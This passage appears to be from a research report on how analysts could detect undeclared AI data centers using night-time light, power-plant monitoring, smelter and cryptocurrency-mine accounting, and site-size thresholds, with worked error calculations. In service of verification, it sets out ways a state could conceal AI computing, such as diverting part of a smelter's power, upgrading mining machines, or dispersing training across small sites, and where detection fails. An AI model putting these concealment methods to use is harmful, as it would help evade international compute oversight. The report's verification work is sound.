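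VIIRS, a newer sensor first launched in 2011, has finer pixels and onboard calibration, and rarely saturates. *ReGNL* (2022) cites a comparison in which the relationship between light and GDP was twice as noisy in DMSP data as in VIIRS data. NASA's Black Marble product corrects VIIRS images for moonlight and cloud and puts them on a grid of about 500 meters. To join the two records, *Unpaired Cross-Domain Calibration of DMSP to VIIRS Nighttime Light Data* (2026) converted DMSP images into VIIRS-like ones. About 75% of the results looked successful by eye, but some saturated city centers came out as checkerboards. Someone looking for AI data centers can usually skip this conversion, because nearly all AI computing capacity is newer than VIIRS.

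VIIRS has two weaknesses of its own. It passes over at about 1:30 a.m., when most shops and offices are dark, whereas the DMSP satellites in the older studies passed between 8:30 and 10 p.m. It also barely responds to blue light, which makes up part of the output of white LEDs. When a city replaces its orange sodium lamps with LEDs, VIIRS can therefore record a drop in brightness that people on the street would not notice. An analyst who estimated electricity demand from the dimmer image would get too low a figure, and the gap between that estimate and actual demand would look like a hidden load.

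### The light from a data center itself

Servers don't need lighting, so a data center emits very little light for the power it uses. Lighting 10 hectares of yards and parking to normal security levels takes about 20 kW, or 0.01% of the power of a 200 MW site. VIIRS would probably record those lamps as a bright spot if the surrounding land were dark, but a warehouse with the same yard would look the same. An owner could also leave the lamps off and give the guards infrared cameras.

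Construction may be easier to notice. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) points out that lights at building sites usually stay on all night for security. A new light in an empty area could therefore show an analyst where to order sharper images, though many such lights would come from innocent building projects or, in oil regions, gas flares. *OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping project for Nigeria, found that flares and industrial lighting made the oil-producing Rivers State look unusually bright. Henderson and colleagues report that 3.1% of the light recorded on land worldwide came from areas where gas flares were the main source.

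### How closely light follows growth and electricity use

Henderson and colleagues compared DMSP light with official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in the same year, they found that a 1% rise in a country's light was associated with a rise of about 0.28% in its GDP. For countries with very poor statistics, they recommended averaging the official growth rate and the rate predicted from light, with roughly equal weights. The combined estimates differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year.

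Night-time light is related to GDP, but only loosely. Gibson and colleagues note that light alone accounts for only 21% of the variation in GDP within countries, and that the R² of 0.77 in the main table also includes the effects of the year.

Electricity use matters more to a searcher than GDP. In Henderson and colleagues' data, 1% more electricity went with only 0.49% more light. Taken at face value, this means a 5% error in measured light becomes an error of about 10% in predicted electricity use. The R² for electricity was 0.56, but this again includes the effects of the year.

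Night-time light indicates the level of economic activity in a place better than changes in that activity. Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, compared Black Marble data with local GDP or income in five countries from 2012 to 2019. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, an area with 10% more light per square kilometer had about 10% more economic activity. The relationship was different in Indonesia and Kenya, and predictions were least accurate in the dimmest places. Fiaschi and colleagues therefore advise against applying a formula from richer countries to poor, rural or weakly lit places without local data, but a secretive state may not publish local data that an analyst could trust.

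Gibson and colleagues studied changes in light and GDP in 3,109 American counties over the same eight years. A 1% rise in a county's light was associated with a rise of only 0.18% in its GDP, and nearly all of that relationship came from land that became lit for the first time. Changes in the brightness of already lit areas predicted almost none of the change in GDP. The country as a whole dimmed while its economy grew. Anyone who expected American electricity demand to follow light would have found a growing gap between the two, even if there were no undeclared data centers.

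Street lighting should be the easiest electricity use to check from space. *Evolution of the energy consumed by street lighting in Spain* (2013) compared official figures for street lighting consumption with night-time light measured by DMSP satellites. The official figures had obvious faults, including abnormal apparent drops in some provinces between 1985 and 1992. Some places also didn't fit the general pattern, and it was unclear from the comparison whether their light measurement or their electricity figure was too high.

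### Do autocracies exaggerate their growth?

The best-known study to test official statistics against night-time light is *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2017, final version 2022). It compared reported GDP with DMSP light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. If every government reported honestly and light followed growth in the same way everywhere, the same rise in light would go with the same rise in reported GDP under any regime. Martinez found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same rise in light.

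Martinez's measure of political freedom runs from 0 for the freest countries to 6 for the least free. Each step up the scale added about 0.021 percentage points to the growth a country reported for a 1% rise in light. When light grew by 10%, a country scoring 6 therefore reported about 1.3 percentage points more growth than one scoring 0. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

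Differences in light use could produce the same pattern without any lying. An autocracy might grow through mines and heavy industry, which add less light for each dollar of output than shops and suburbs do. Martinez allowed for many such differences, and the pattern remained. The pattern was also stronger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, which ordinary differences in lighting would not easily explain. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says that when GDP is broken into its parts, the overstatement appears in public investment and government consumption but not in trade, where another country's records could expose it.

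A more technical objection is that the result depends on a small part of the data. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) shows that removing 110 of the 3,895 observations, less than 3%, reverses the direction of the effect, and that at least 29 must be removed to reverse it. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) repeated the analysis with a method less sensitive to extreme values and found a slightly smaller effect, which took 170 removals to reverse. These tests show that the result depends heavily on a few countries and years, but not that Martinez was wrong, because they remove whichever observations support the result most.

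The larger problem is that the 35% is an average over many countries and two decades, so a searcher can't use it to establish that a particular government falsified its figures for a particular year. The motives also differ, because a state hiding a data center would want its electricity use to look smaller, while the governments in this study wanted their economies to look bigger.

### China and North Korea

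The answer can differ greatly from one country to another. In 2015 China's stock market crashed, yet official growth slowed only from 7.2% to 6.8%, and many observers suspected that the true figure was much lower. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night-time light as an independent benchmark for weighting other indicators, such as electricity use. Indicators that followed changes in light more closely across Chinese provinces received more weight. The estimates were evidence against a sharp contraction in late 2015 and were consistent with growth above the official rate.

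This doesn't refute Martinez's average, since one country can differ from the rest. But it is a reason not to assume that an autocracy's figures are wrong in the expected direction.

*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks cities by reported GDP and separately by light, then compares the two positions. This avoids having to know the exact relationship between GDP and light. An analyst could do the same with electricity, looking for the province whose reported use is most out of line with its light. The study also tests its measure against documented cases of local falsification, and a search for false electricity figures would need a similar test. A province with a new aluminum smelter, for example, would stand out even if its figures were accurate.

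North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so there are few official figures to compare with its night-time light. Henderson and colleagues found that the country's average brightness fell by 7.4% between 1992 and 2008, while South Korea's rose by 72%. *What do we know about poverty in North Korea?* (Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, 2020) used VIIRS light to estimate that about 60% of North Koreans lived in extreme poverty in 2018. The estimate had to rely on the relationship between light and income in other countries, and Fiaschi and colleagues found that such relationships transfer poorly to dim places.

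A large data center might make some North Korean cities darker at night. South Korean estimates put the North's generation at around 25 TWh a year, and a 1 GW site would use more than a quarter of that. The state has so little power to spare that it would probably have to cut supplies to cities and factories. Fuel shortages or a drought would have the same effect, so dimming would only be a reason to look further.

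### Estimating what power plants produce

An analyst can't use night-time lights to detect that a state has left a data center's electricity out of both its generation and consumption figures. The data center uses electricity but adds almost no light, so the false consumption figure would fit the light better than the true one. The analyst has to measure generation to detect the omission.

Large coal plants are fairly easy to observe. A plant producing 1,000 MW of electricity also gives off about 1,500 MW of heat, much of it through cooling towers that can release vapor plumes hundreds of meters long. Other plants discharge warm water into a river or the sea, and thermal satellites can sometimes detect the warmer water.

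Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual sources, uses software to recognize vapor plumes in satellite images and estimate how much of the time a power plant runs. It trained the software on plants with published output data, and the software may be less accurate in countries without such data. For many plants without a usable plume, Climate TRACE relies on typical output figures based partly on national statistics, so those estimates are not an independent check on the same statistics.

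Even if an analyst identified every plume correctly, the estimate of a plant's output would still have a large error, because each image shows only a moment. Suppose the analyst gets 50 clear images of a 1,000 MW plant in a year, and the plant is running in half of them. If the images are independent, the true share of time it ran could be from about 36% to 64%, which is an error of up to 1.2 TWh a year in either direction. Plants often run or stand idle for weeks at a time, so the images are less independent and the real error is larger. A plume also doesn't show whether the plant is running at half or full power.

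Carbon dioxide is more closely tied to output, since a coal plant emits a fairly constant amount for each megawatt-hour. *Quantifying CO2 Emissions From Individual Power Plants From Space* (Nassar et al., 2017) used data from NASA's OCO-2 satellite to estimate daily emissions at a few American plants, and the estimates were within 1% to 17% of the reported figures. But OCO-2 measures a strip only about 10 kilometers wide and seldom passes close enough to a given plant in clear weather, so a good estimate of a plant's emissions on one day is weak evidence of its emissions over a year.

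Nitrogen dioxide is easier to measure often, but it is a poor guide to output because emissions depend heavily on pollution controls, as at Southaven. In China, power plants' emissions fell sharply in the years after 2011 as operators installed controls, even though output didn't fall. A state that installed better controls while secretly raising output could keep its nitrogen dioxide steady.

None of these methods would detect a state lowering the reported output of 100 plants by 2% each. They would work much better if all the unreported electricity came from one plant. A plant that the government lists as closed should have no plume, so two or three clear images of a plume would be enough to show that the listing was false.

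### A worked comparison of generation and light

The imaginary country again generates 100 TWh a year, but this time the analyst distrusts all its statistics and uses only outside measurements. A hidden data center with 1 GW of facility power uses 7 TWh a year.

The country has ten coal plants that each produce about 6 TWh. The analyst's estimate for each plant has an error of 15%, mostly because there are few images. These errors partly cancel when the plants are added together, but the method might also be 5% too high or too low at every plant, and that error doesn't cancel. Weather and river data give the output of dams, wind turbines and solar panels to within 8%. The analyst measures light to within 5%, and converting it to electricity demand raises the error to 10%. The errors in the table are standard errors.

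| Item | Estimate (TWh) | Error (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal generation, from plumes and gases | 60 | 4.1 |
| Other generation, from weather and river data | 40 | 3.2 |
| Total generation | 100 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary demand and losses, from light | 93 | 9.3 |
| Difference | 7 | 10.7 |

The difference happens to equal the data center's use exactly, but its 95% range runs from −14 to 28 TWh, so the same measurements would be consistent with no hidden site or with four of this size. A hidden site would have to draw about 3 GW, a fifth of the country's electricity, before the difference was clearly above zero.

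The errors in this example are assumptions, and the one for light is probably too small because it leaves out any departure by the country from the average relationship. The official accounts of the imaginary country in the previous section had an error of only 1.7 TWh, so satellite measurements are a better guide than official figures only when the state publishes nothing or has falsified its figures on a very large scale.

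Comparing two years would help somewhat, since most of a constant 5% error in the plant estimates would cancel. If the error fell to 2.5 TWh for the change in generation and 3.8 TWh for the change in ordinary demand, a rise of 7 TWh in the difference would still have a 95% range of about −2 to 16 TWh, which includes zero. Even this assumes that the analyst can measure the change in light to within 2% and convert it reliably to electricity. Judging by the American counties, the conversion would be harder than the measurement.

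The comparison doesn't work for China as a whole, for the same reason the official totals don't. It works better where a hidden site would use most of the local electricity. For example, a remote valley might have one 1,200 MW coal plant and one town. Plumes suggest that the plant produces 8 TWh a year, with an error of 15%, and the town's light suggests that it uses 1 TWh, with an error of 30%. The difference is again 7 TWh, but the 95% range is now 4.6 to 9.4 TWh. The large error in the town's demand adds little to this range because the town uses so little of the power.

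The analyst would then have to check where the rest goes. If high-voltage lines leave the valley, the plant may be supplying a distant city. If no line out of the valley could carry that much power, something in the valley must be using an average of about 800 MW. Satellite images might show an aluminum smelter there, which could account for all of it.

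## Checking whether a smelter or cryptocurrency mine conceals computing

An aluminum smelter that seems to explain a valley's high power use could also hide a data center that draws part of that power. The smelter already has high-voltage lines, a large substation and a well-known reason to draw hundreds of megawatts day and night. If the owner makes less metal and diverts the spare power to AI chips, the region's electricity use stays the same and no new power line is needed. A cryptocurrency mine offers similar cover, and its buildings are already full of computers.

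Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued on a podcast that China could train AI at the site of its largest aluminum smelter, which he said draws more than 5 GW, and build ten other smelters to replace the lost metal. He said outsiders probably wouldn't notice, even if this created the world's largest AI data center. Teague and colleagues consider a data center easier to disguise in an ordinary industrial building than underground or underwater, because deliveries and staff attract no attention and little construction is visible. However, they add that a data center in an industrial building may be easier to detect once it exists.

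Converting a whole smelter of that size would be harder than Patel suggests. With 5 GW, the site could run 2.5 to 2.9 million H100s, more than the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in all of China at the end of 2025. The site would stop producing about 3 million tonnes of aluminum a year, and replacement smelters would need another 5 GW and new power lines. China has also capped its smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year since 2017, so it would have to explain ten new smelters. A more realistic plan would be to keep the smelter running and divert a small share of its power.

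### Comparing a smelter's power with its metal

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a direct current through alumina (aluminum oxide) dissolved in a molten salt at about 960°C. The cells stand in long rows called potlines, connected so that the same current flows through each cell in turn. The electricity they need follows from the chemistry:

kilowatt-hours per tonne = 2,980 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency

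Current efficiency is the share of the current that ends up producing metal. At 4.2 volts and 94% efficiency, a tonne takes about 13,300 kWh. Power conversion and other equipment bring the total to around 14 MWh. These are typical figures for a smelter that makes a million tonnes a year:

| Flow | For each tonne of metal | Whole smelter, each day |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14 MWh | 38,400 MWh (a steady 1,600 MW) |
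| Alumina delivered | 1.93 tonnes | 5,300 tonnes |
| Carbon consumed | 0.4 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |
| Metal shipped | 1 tonne | 2,740 tonnes |

If the owner shut down 5% of the cells and gave their 80 MW to a data center, that power could run 39,000 to 46,000 H100s with their cooling, or 70,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents of chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Alumina deliveries would fall from about 80 rail wagons a day to 76. The owner could report the smelter's aluminum output truthfully, because dividing the same electricity by 5% less aluminum gives 14.7 MWh a tonne, and working smelters range from about 13 to 15.

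An analyst who knows the metal output and the electricity per tonne to within 3% each can predict the smelter's power to within about 4%, or 68 MW. The diverted 80 MW is little more than one standard error. A hidden data center would have to draw around 135 MW to stand out clearly, enough for at least 67,000 H100s. An outsider would struggle to reach even that accuracy, because alumina may arrive by conveyor from a refinery next door, and stockpiles can hide a shortfall for months.

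An owner could also hide computing by making the smelter more efficient. Cutting its electricity use from 14 to 13 MWh a tonne would free 114 MW for computing without changing the amount of alumina used, the amount of metal produced or the site's total power use. An inspector would have to measure the cells to detect this.

Aluminum smelters emit fluorocarbons, mostly when a cell runs short of alumina. Few other industries release much of these gases, so finding them downwind is good evidence that a plant is making aluminum. But emissions per tonne of aluminum vary more than tenfold between smelters, depending on how well the operators control the cells. An analyst could use the gases to check a claim that a smelter is running, but not to detect a 5% drop in output.

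An inspector who can enter the site can do much better by metering the power going into the potlines and subtracting it from the site's total. The remainder runs fans, furnaces and compressors, and might come to 60 MW at a smelter of this size. An 80 MW data center would more than double it.

An analyst could measure the potlines' magnetic field from outside the fence. A modern potline carries about 400,000 amperes, out along one building and back along another. If the buildings are a kilometer long and 80 meters apart, the field a kilometer away is roughly 3 microteslas, about 6% of the Earth's field. A fall in the field could show that a potline had stopped. The measurement wouldn't reveal a few disconnected cells, because the current through the others would stay the same.

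### What computing would add to a smelter

Chips need equipment that a smelter doesn't have. A potline's power converters deliver a very large current at over a thousand volts, which servers can't use, so the data center would need its own transformers and switchgear. It would also need sealed halls, because the dust and fluoride fumes around the cells would damage electronics. At the density used earlier, 80 MW of computing takes up about 16,000 square meters. Shutting 5% of the cells doesn't free a building of that size, so the owner would need a spare building or a new one.

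The cooling equipment would be the most visible addition. Removing 80 MW of heat takes almost 60 chillers of the size described earlier, and a smelter has no obvious use for them. Cooling towers would be less conspicuous, because smelters already use water to cool freshly cast metal. Six cooling-tower fans as large as those at Google's Omaha site would be enough. Hot roofs over the cells in a thermal image would confirm that the smelter was working but wouldn't rule out computing in the next building.

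Fiber and staff are weaker clues. A training site can operate with a thin buried cable, and a smelter employs more people than a data center of similar size. Data Center Dynamics reports that one 394 MW site in Texas expected to need about 300 full-time staff. AL Circle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* reports that a smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, with a 482 MW grid connection, cut more than 600 jobs when it stopped production in 2022. A few hundred technicians could replace some of the smelter workers without changing the traffic at the gate, although every technician would know what was inside.

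Smelters that have closed or cut production deserve particular attention because they have spare power. The Hawesville smelter kept its grid connection after it closed. AL Circle's *From aluminium smelter to data centre* reports that Century Aluminum completed the site's sale to TeraWulf, which plans to put computing there, in February 2026. The same month, Alcoa was offering ten sites for data centers, some idle and some running below capacity, according to AL Circle's *Alcoa follows Century in turning aluminum smelters into data centres* (2026). S&P Global reports that only four of the 25 primary smelters operating in the United States in 2000 remain.

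A smelter running at half capacity is much better cover for a data center than one known to have closed. It has spare power and empty floor space, and it still ships enough metal to look busy. At a smelter known to have closed, any large power load needs a new explanation.

### How a mine differs from an AI hall

Bitcoin mining machines make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards correct guesses with new coins. Each machine works almost independently, unlike the chips in a training run, and this explains many of the differences between a mine and an AI data center.

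| Feature | Typical bitcoin mine | AI training hall |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Air-cooled machines of about 3 kW on open shelves | Racks that can draw over 100 kW |
| Cooling | Fans blowing outside air through the building; sometimes tanks of liquid | Liquid piped to the chips, with chillers or towers outside |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | Fast links between all the chips |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and diesel generators |
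| When electricity is expensive | Often shuts down | Usually keeps running |

The first four differences are less reliable if the owner is trying to hide the chips. A secret site could omit backup generators, the network is indoors, and some mines already use liquid cooling with large units outside.

The last difference is harder to hide from anyone with hourly electricity data. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes how miners use less power when wholesale prices rise, and how Texas enrolled large customers, many of them miners, to cut up to 1,530 MW at times of peak demand. A supposed mine that kept running when electricity cost more than its bitcoin could earn would look suspicious. The owner could pause training then, but expensive chips would sit idle. The test wouldn't work in a country with fixed electricity prices.

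An inspector can also compare a mine's power use with the coins it produces, as with a smelter's power use and metal output. The bitcoin network issues about 450 new coins a day. The mining company Riot Platforms mined 1,473 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Baxtel, or around 3.6% of the total. If a mine used 3.6% of the network's electricity but earned a much smaller share of the coins, its operator would need to explain the difference.

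This comparison is less precise than the one for aluminum, because old mining machines can use twice as much electricity per guess as new ones. The owner of a 300 MW mine could replace old machines with new ones, earn the same number of coins with 150 MW, and use the other 150 MW to run at least 74,000 H100s. An inspector would need a list of the machines to notice the change. The owner could also buy coins and present them as the mine's output.

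### What changed when mines became AI data centers

Past conversions show how much a mine has to change, although their owners were building quickly and had no reason to hide the work. The best documented is in Denton, Texas, where the mining company Core Scientific converted a site for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* dates the start of construction to November 2024. AI capacity reached 8 MW in May 2025, 67 MW by the end of that year and 262 MW by July 2026. By then seven buildings were running, with an estimated 253,000 H100-equivalents, and the fit-out of an eighth was due to finish in May 2027.

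Those seven buildings took about 20 months, as long as the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus took from bare ground. The existing mine saved the wait for a grid connection but not much building work. State records describe plans to convert the mining buildings and to build around the existing site. The work included pouring concrete, which a satellite could have seen. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports that summer storms stopped contractors from pouring it and delayed construction by about 60 days.

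Once the halls were ready, the chips arrived quickly. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports that the site had received only a few racks as of November 2025 but had more than 16,000 chips by the end of December. Workers brought over 2,000 online in a single day. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 8 MW that Epoch AI counts from May, unless the customer was paying for power before it had many chips to use it. A searcher would have had a few weeks to see the chip deliveries, compared with a year to see the construction.

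Converting Core Scientific's much smaller mine in Marble, North Carolina, took almost two years, from the announcement in June 2024 to the handover of the full 65 MW in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*. A satellite image from April 2026 showed the main hall and a yard of supporting equipment nearly complete. w.media's *Core Scientific expands its Pecos campus for AI data centers* (2026) describes a larger conversion under way at a Texas site where mining uses 300 MW.

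Other conversions may change a site's exterior less. The company IREN announced in 2025 that it would replace mining machines with Nvidia chips at its sites in British Columbia. Air-cooled AI servers can use some of the same power and ventilation equipment as mining machines, so an owner who accepted fewer chips per building might need little new equipment outdoors. Core Scientific's site in Dalton, Georgia, was a vacant factory when the company bought it in 2018, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2*, and now has an estimated 32,000 H100-equivalents on 28 MW of IT power. A state could spread a project over several sites small enough to fit in ordinary factories.

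### Rockdale, from smelter to mine to AI hosting

Rockdale, Texas, has had all three uses. Alcoa opened an aluminum smelter there in 1952, near lignite coal for its power plant, and stopped making aluminum in 2008. Cryptocurrency companies moved in about a decade later, attracted by the power lines and cheap electricity. By 2024 the former smelter site had two large cryptocurrency mines, and their operators told the EIA that each could need up to 500 MW. Riot Platforms, which owns one of them, now gives that mine's capacity as 700 MW.

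AI hosting has begun on a small scale. Data Center Map's *Riot Patforms Rockdale* records that the chip company AMD leased 25 MW in January 2026 and another 25 MW in April, together about 7% of Riot's capacity at the site. Outsiders know about this change because Riot announced it. If Riot switches off mining machines to make room, the site's total demand may barely change, and a heat image like the one described earlier would show warm cooling equipment in either case.

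The cost of Riot's first conversion at Rockdale suggests that it was fairly light. Loadline (2026), an analysis of Riot's disclosures, puts the cost at $3.6 million per megawatt, or about $90 million for 25 MW. Core Scientific's budget of up to $6.1 billion for Denton comes to over $15 million per megawatt, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Loadline warns against applying the Rockdale figure to the rest of the site, because denser halls would need different cooling. Riot's newer design at Corsicana, also in Texas, puts 168 MW of IT power in one building and can cool all of it with liquid. A state trying to avoid visible construction would probably prefer the cheaper kind of conversion and accept less computing in each hall.

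### The American count of mines

In 2024 the EIA knew of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The often-quoted total of 10,275 MW covers only the 101 whose maximum power it could establish, so the true total was higher. That alone could power 5 to 6 million H100s. Few of these mines could house AI chips without major work, but a searcher who relied on electricity use alone would have to consider them all.

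The EIA built its list of mines from company reports, news articles, trade publications, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. As a check, it took the American share of an outside estimate of the bitcoin network's electricity use, which gave 25 to 91 TWh a year. The mines on its list would use about 70 TWh a year if they ran at 80% of capacity. That falls within the range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak check.

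The EIA found more specific evidence in power plant records. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of their output on site. A searcher could look for the same pattern at other plants, including ones with no known mine.

The EIA also planned a mandatory monthly survey of miners but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government. If a government with open records and a free press can't find all the mines in its own territory, a foreign analyst's list of mines in a secretive country will have larger gaps.

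### How utilities and police find illegal mines

Cryptocurrency mines that steal electricity are the closest thing to a large sample of hidden computing sites that were later found. In November 2025, Malaysia's energy ministry said the national power company had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal mining at 13,827 premises. At about 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is around 10 TWh, or a combined average of roughly 200 MW across all the premises. Most of them therefore used far less power than an AI data center.

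The main method is to meter the transformer that supplies a street or industrial estate and compare its reading with the total on the customers' meters. If more power goes in than the customers pay for, somebody is bypassing a meter. Malaysian investigators then narrow the search with drone-mounted thermal cameras and handheld sensors that detect heavy electricity use. Neighbors also report noise and heat.

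Heat and electricity can still lead investigators to the wrong conclusion. In May 2021, police near Birmingham, England, raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm. They had reports of frequent visitors, could see wiring and ventilation ducts, and had flown a drone that recorded a lot of heat. Inside, they instead found about 100 bitcoin machines running on stolen electricity.

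Malaysia's success with meters has little bearing on finding a state's data center hidden in a smelter, because the smelter would pay for all its electricity and the meter readings would match. The power company might also be helping to hide it. Tip-offs are more relevant, since a state project needs builders, electricians and technicians who could talk. We also can't calculate a miss rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many illegal mines the investigators failed to find.

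### How well the disguise would work

Patel is probably right that an outsider using electricity data alone couldn't detect a modest data center in a large smelter. In his example of a 5 GW smelter, 5% of the power is 250 MW, enough for more than 100,000 H100s, and that 5% would fall within the ordinary uncertainty about the smelter's efficiency. He concludes that controlling chips is a better way to limit Chinese AI than looking for power.

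Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about detection. They judge that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though not impossible, and acknowledge that there has been very little research on deliberate concealment. The conversions at Denton and Marble support this judgment to some extent, since both involved months of visible work at sites that already had power. But those sites were built for speed and density, and nobody has published a test in which analysts tried to identify a smelter or mine with AI chips hidden inside.

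Much depends on whether inspectors can enter the site, because a smelter's operator can attribute an extra 80 MW of electricity use to smelting but can't easily explain a hall full of AI servers. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors faced with ambiguous signs could first ask for clarification, then investigate the site and demand more intrusive checks if the answers were unsatisfactory. At a smelter, they could request cell voltages and production records before sending someone to meter the potlines.

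An intelligence service that can't enter the sites could watch them by satellite, since the list is fairly short. The United States has four working smelters, and the EIA lists 137 cryptocurrency mines. Photographing them all four times a year would cost about $564,000, at $1,000 for each sharp image. Analysts could compare each new image with the last and look for added cooling units, transformers or unexplained buildings. They would miss chips installed before the first image, unless an archive held an image from before the installation.

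## Small, underground, off-grid and underwater sites

An intelligence service can watch a short list of smelters and cryptocurrency mines by satellite, but it can't watch every building that might hold a thousand AI chips. A search that finds nothing is evidence only against sites it would have detected, so a searcher has to know which sites each method would miss. Size affects detection most, but a site can also be hard to detect because it is underground, generates its own power or sits on the seabed.

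### How detection weakens as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten considered sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents and judged the size at which each method stops working. They equated 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW and scaled that figure down for smaller sites.

A 10 MW data center would probably have an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. This equipment only makes economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, so it stands out beside a small building. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, which are also found outside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units look like the ordinary air conditioners that serve 43% of American commercial buildings.

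Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A steady 10 MW load is noticeable in a utility's records, though paper mills and large hospitals can draw as much. A steady 100 kW load is typical of a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States has millions.

The table gives their ratings, first for an owner who makes no effort to hide the site and then for one who does.

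| Method | Owner hiding the site? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | No | Works | Works | Partly | Fails |
| Aircraft | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power monitoring | No | Works | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Power monitoring | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |

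Aircraft are slightly better than satellites at detecting a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents because they can photograph the building from the side and in centimeter detail. But a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over, and power monitoring needs the utility's help, while satellites need no one's permission.

These ratings are judgments, not measured detection rates. The 10 MW limit is based on the small test of Clymer's classifier described earlier, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have better tools. They consider the effect of deliberate concealment even less certain. Their summary for a general audience, *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), concludes that a pause in AI development seems enforceable if violating it would take more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If so, a satellite search that finds nothing is weak evidence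 of compliance with the strictest proposed training ban, which 1,000 H100s could break in a month.

Stating the limit in megawatts would be safer, because satellites detect cooling equipment, not chips. A site drawing 10 MW can run 5,000 to 6,000 H100s. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it could run 9,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building, around 40,000. As chips become more efficient, a search that rules out every site above 10 MW leaves room for more hidden computing each year.

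### The number of ordinary data centers

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, July 2023) estimated how many data centers of each size existed worldwide before most of the recent building boom. Its ranges are 70% confidence intervals.

| Power capacity | Data centers |
|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 |
| 10 to 100 MW | 225–1,100 |
| All above 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
| All above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

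These figures are now out of date, and they were uncertain at the time. Pilz and Heim relied on public data that covered the United States and Europe much better than China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim warned that the count above 10 MW was probably too low.

Pilz and Heim's central estimate was about 500 data centers above 10 MW. Lowering the limit to 0.1 MW raises the number of candidates to between 10,000 and 30,000, or 20 to 60 times as many. Fifty inspection teams, each visiting one site a week, could check 500 data centers in ten weeks, but would need about four to twelve years to check the larger number. Even then, they would have visited only buildings that somebody had already identified as data centers.

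### Training across many sites

Small sites matter more if they can work together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a single developer using many sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from many parties pooling their chips, as contributors to the model INTELLECT-1 did. A secret state project would have a single developer, since recruiting strangers over the internet would reveal it.

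Epoch AI finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the frontier. It also finds that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough computing power for a frontier model this decade, but this forecast is less reassuring about a state that already owns the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide each of 20 sites with 5,000 chips, because each site's chips would draw only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. It therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding the buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that small dispersed sites can escape heat and power monitoring but need more chips in total, which makes chip tracking and whistleblowers more important.

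Spreading computing across many sites gives a searcher more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. The true figure would probably be lower, because an owner would tend to use the same disguise at every site, and a searcher fooled by one could be fooled by all. Finding one site also wouldn't reveal where the others were or prove that they existed.

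A group of linked, medium-sized data centers is also not suspicious in itself. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that utilities are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one multi-gigawatt site. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for building near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Outside analysts may also have no record of many such sites. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as warning that data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

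### What has to leave an underground site

An underground data center produces as much heat as one on the surface, and the surrounding rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb much of it. If a cavern had 50,000 square meters of wall kept 20°C above the rock's natural temperature, the rock would absorb only about 0.5% of the heat that a 100 MW site releases in a year.

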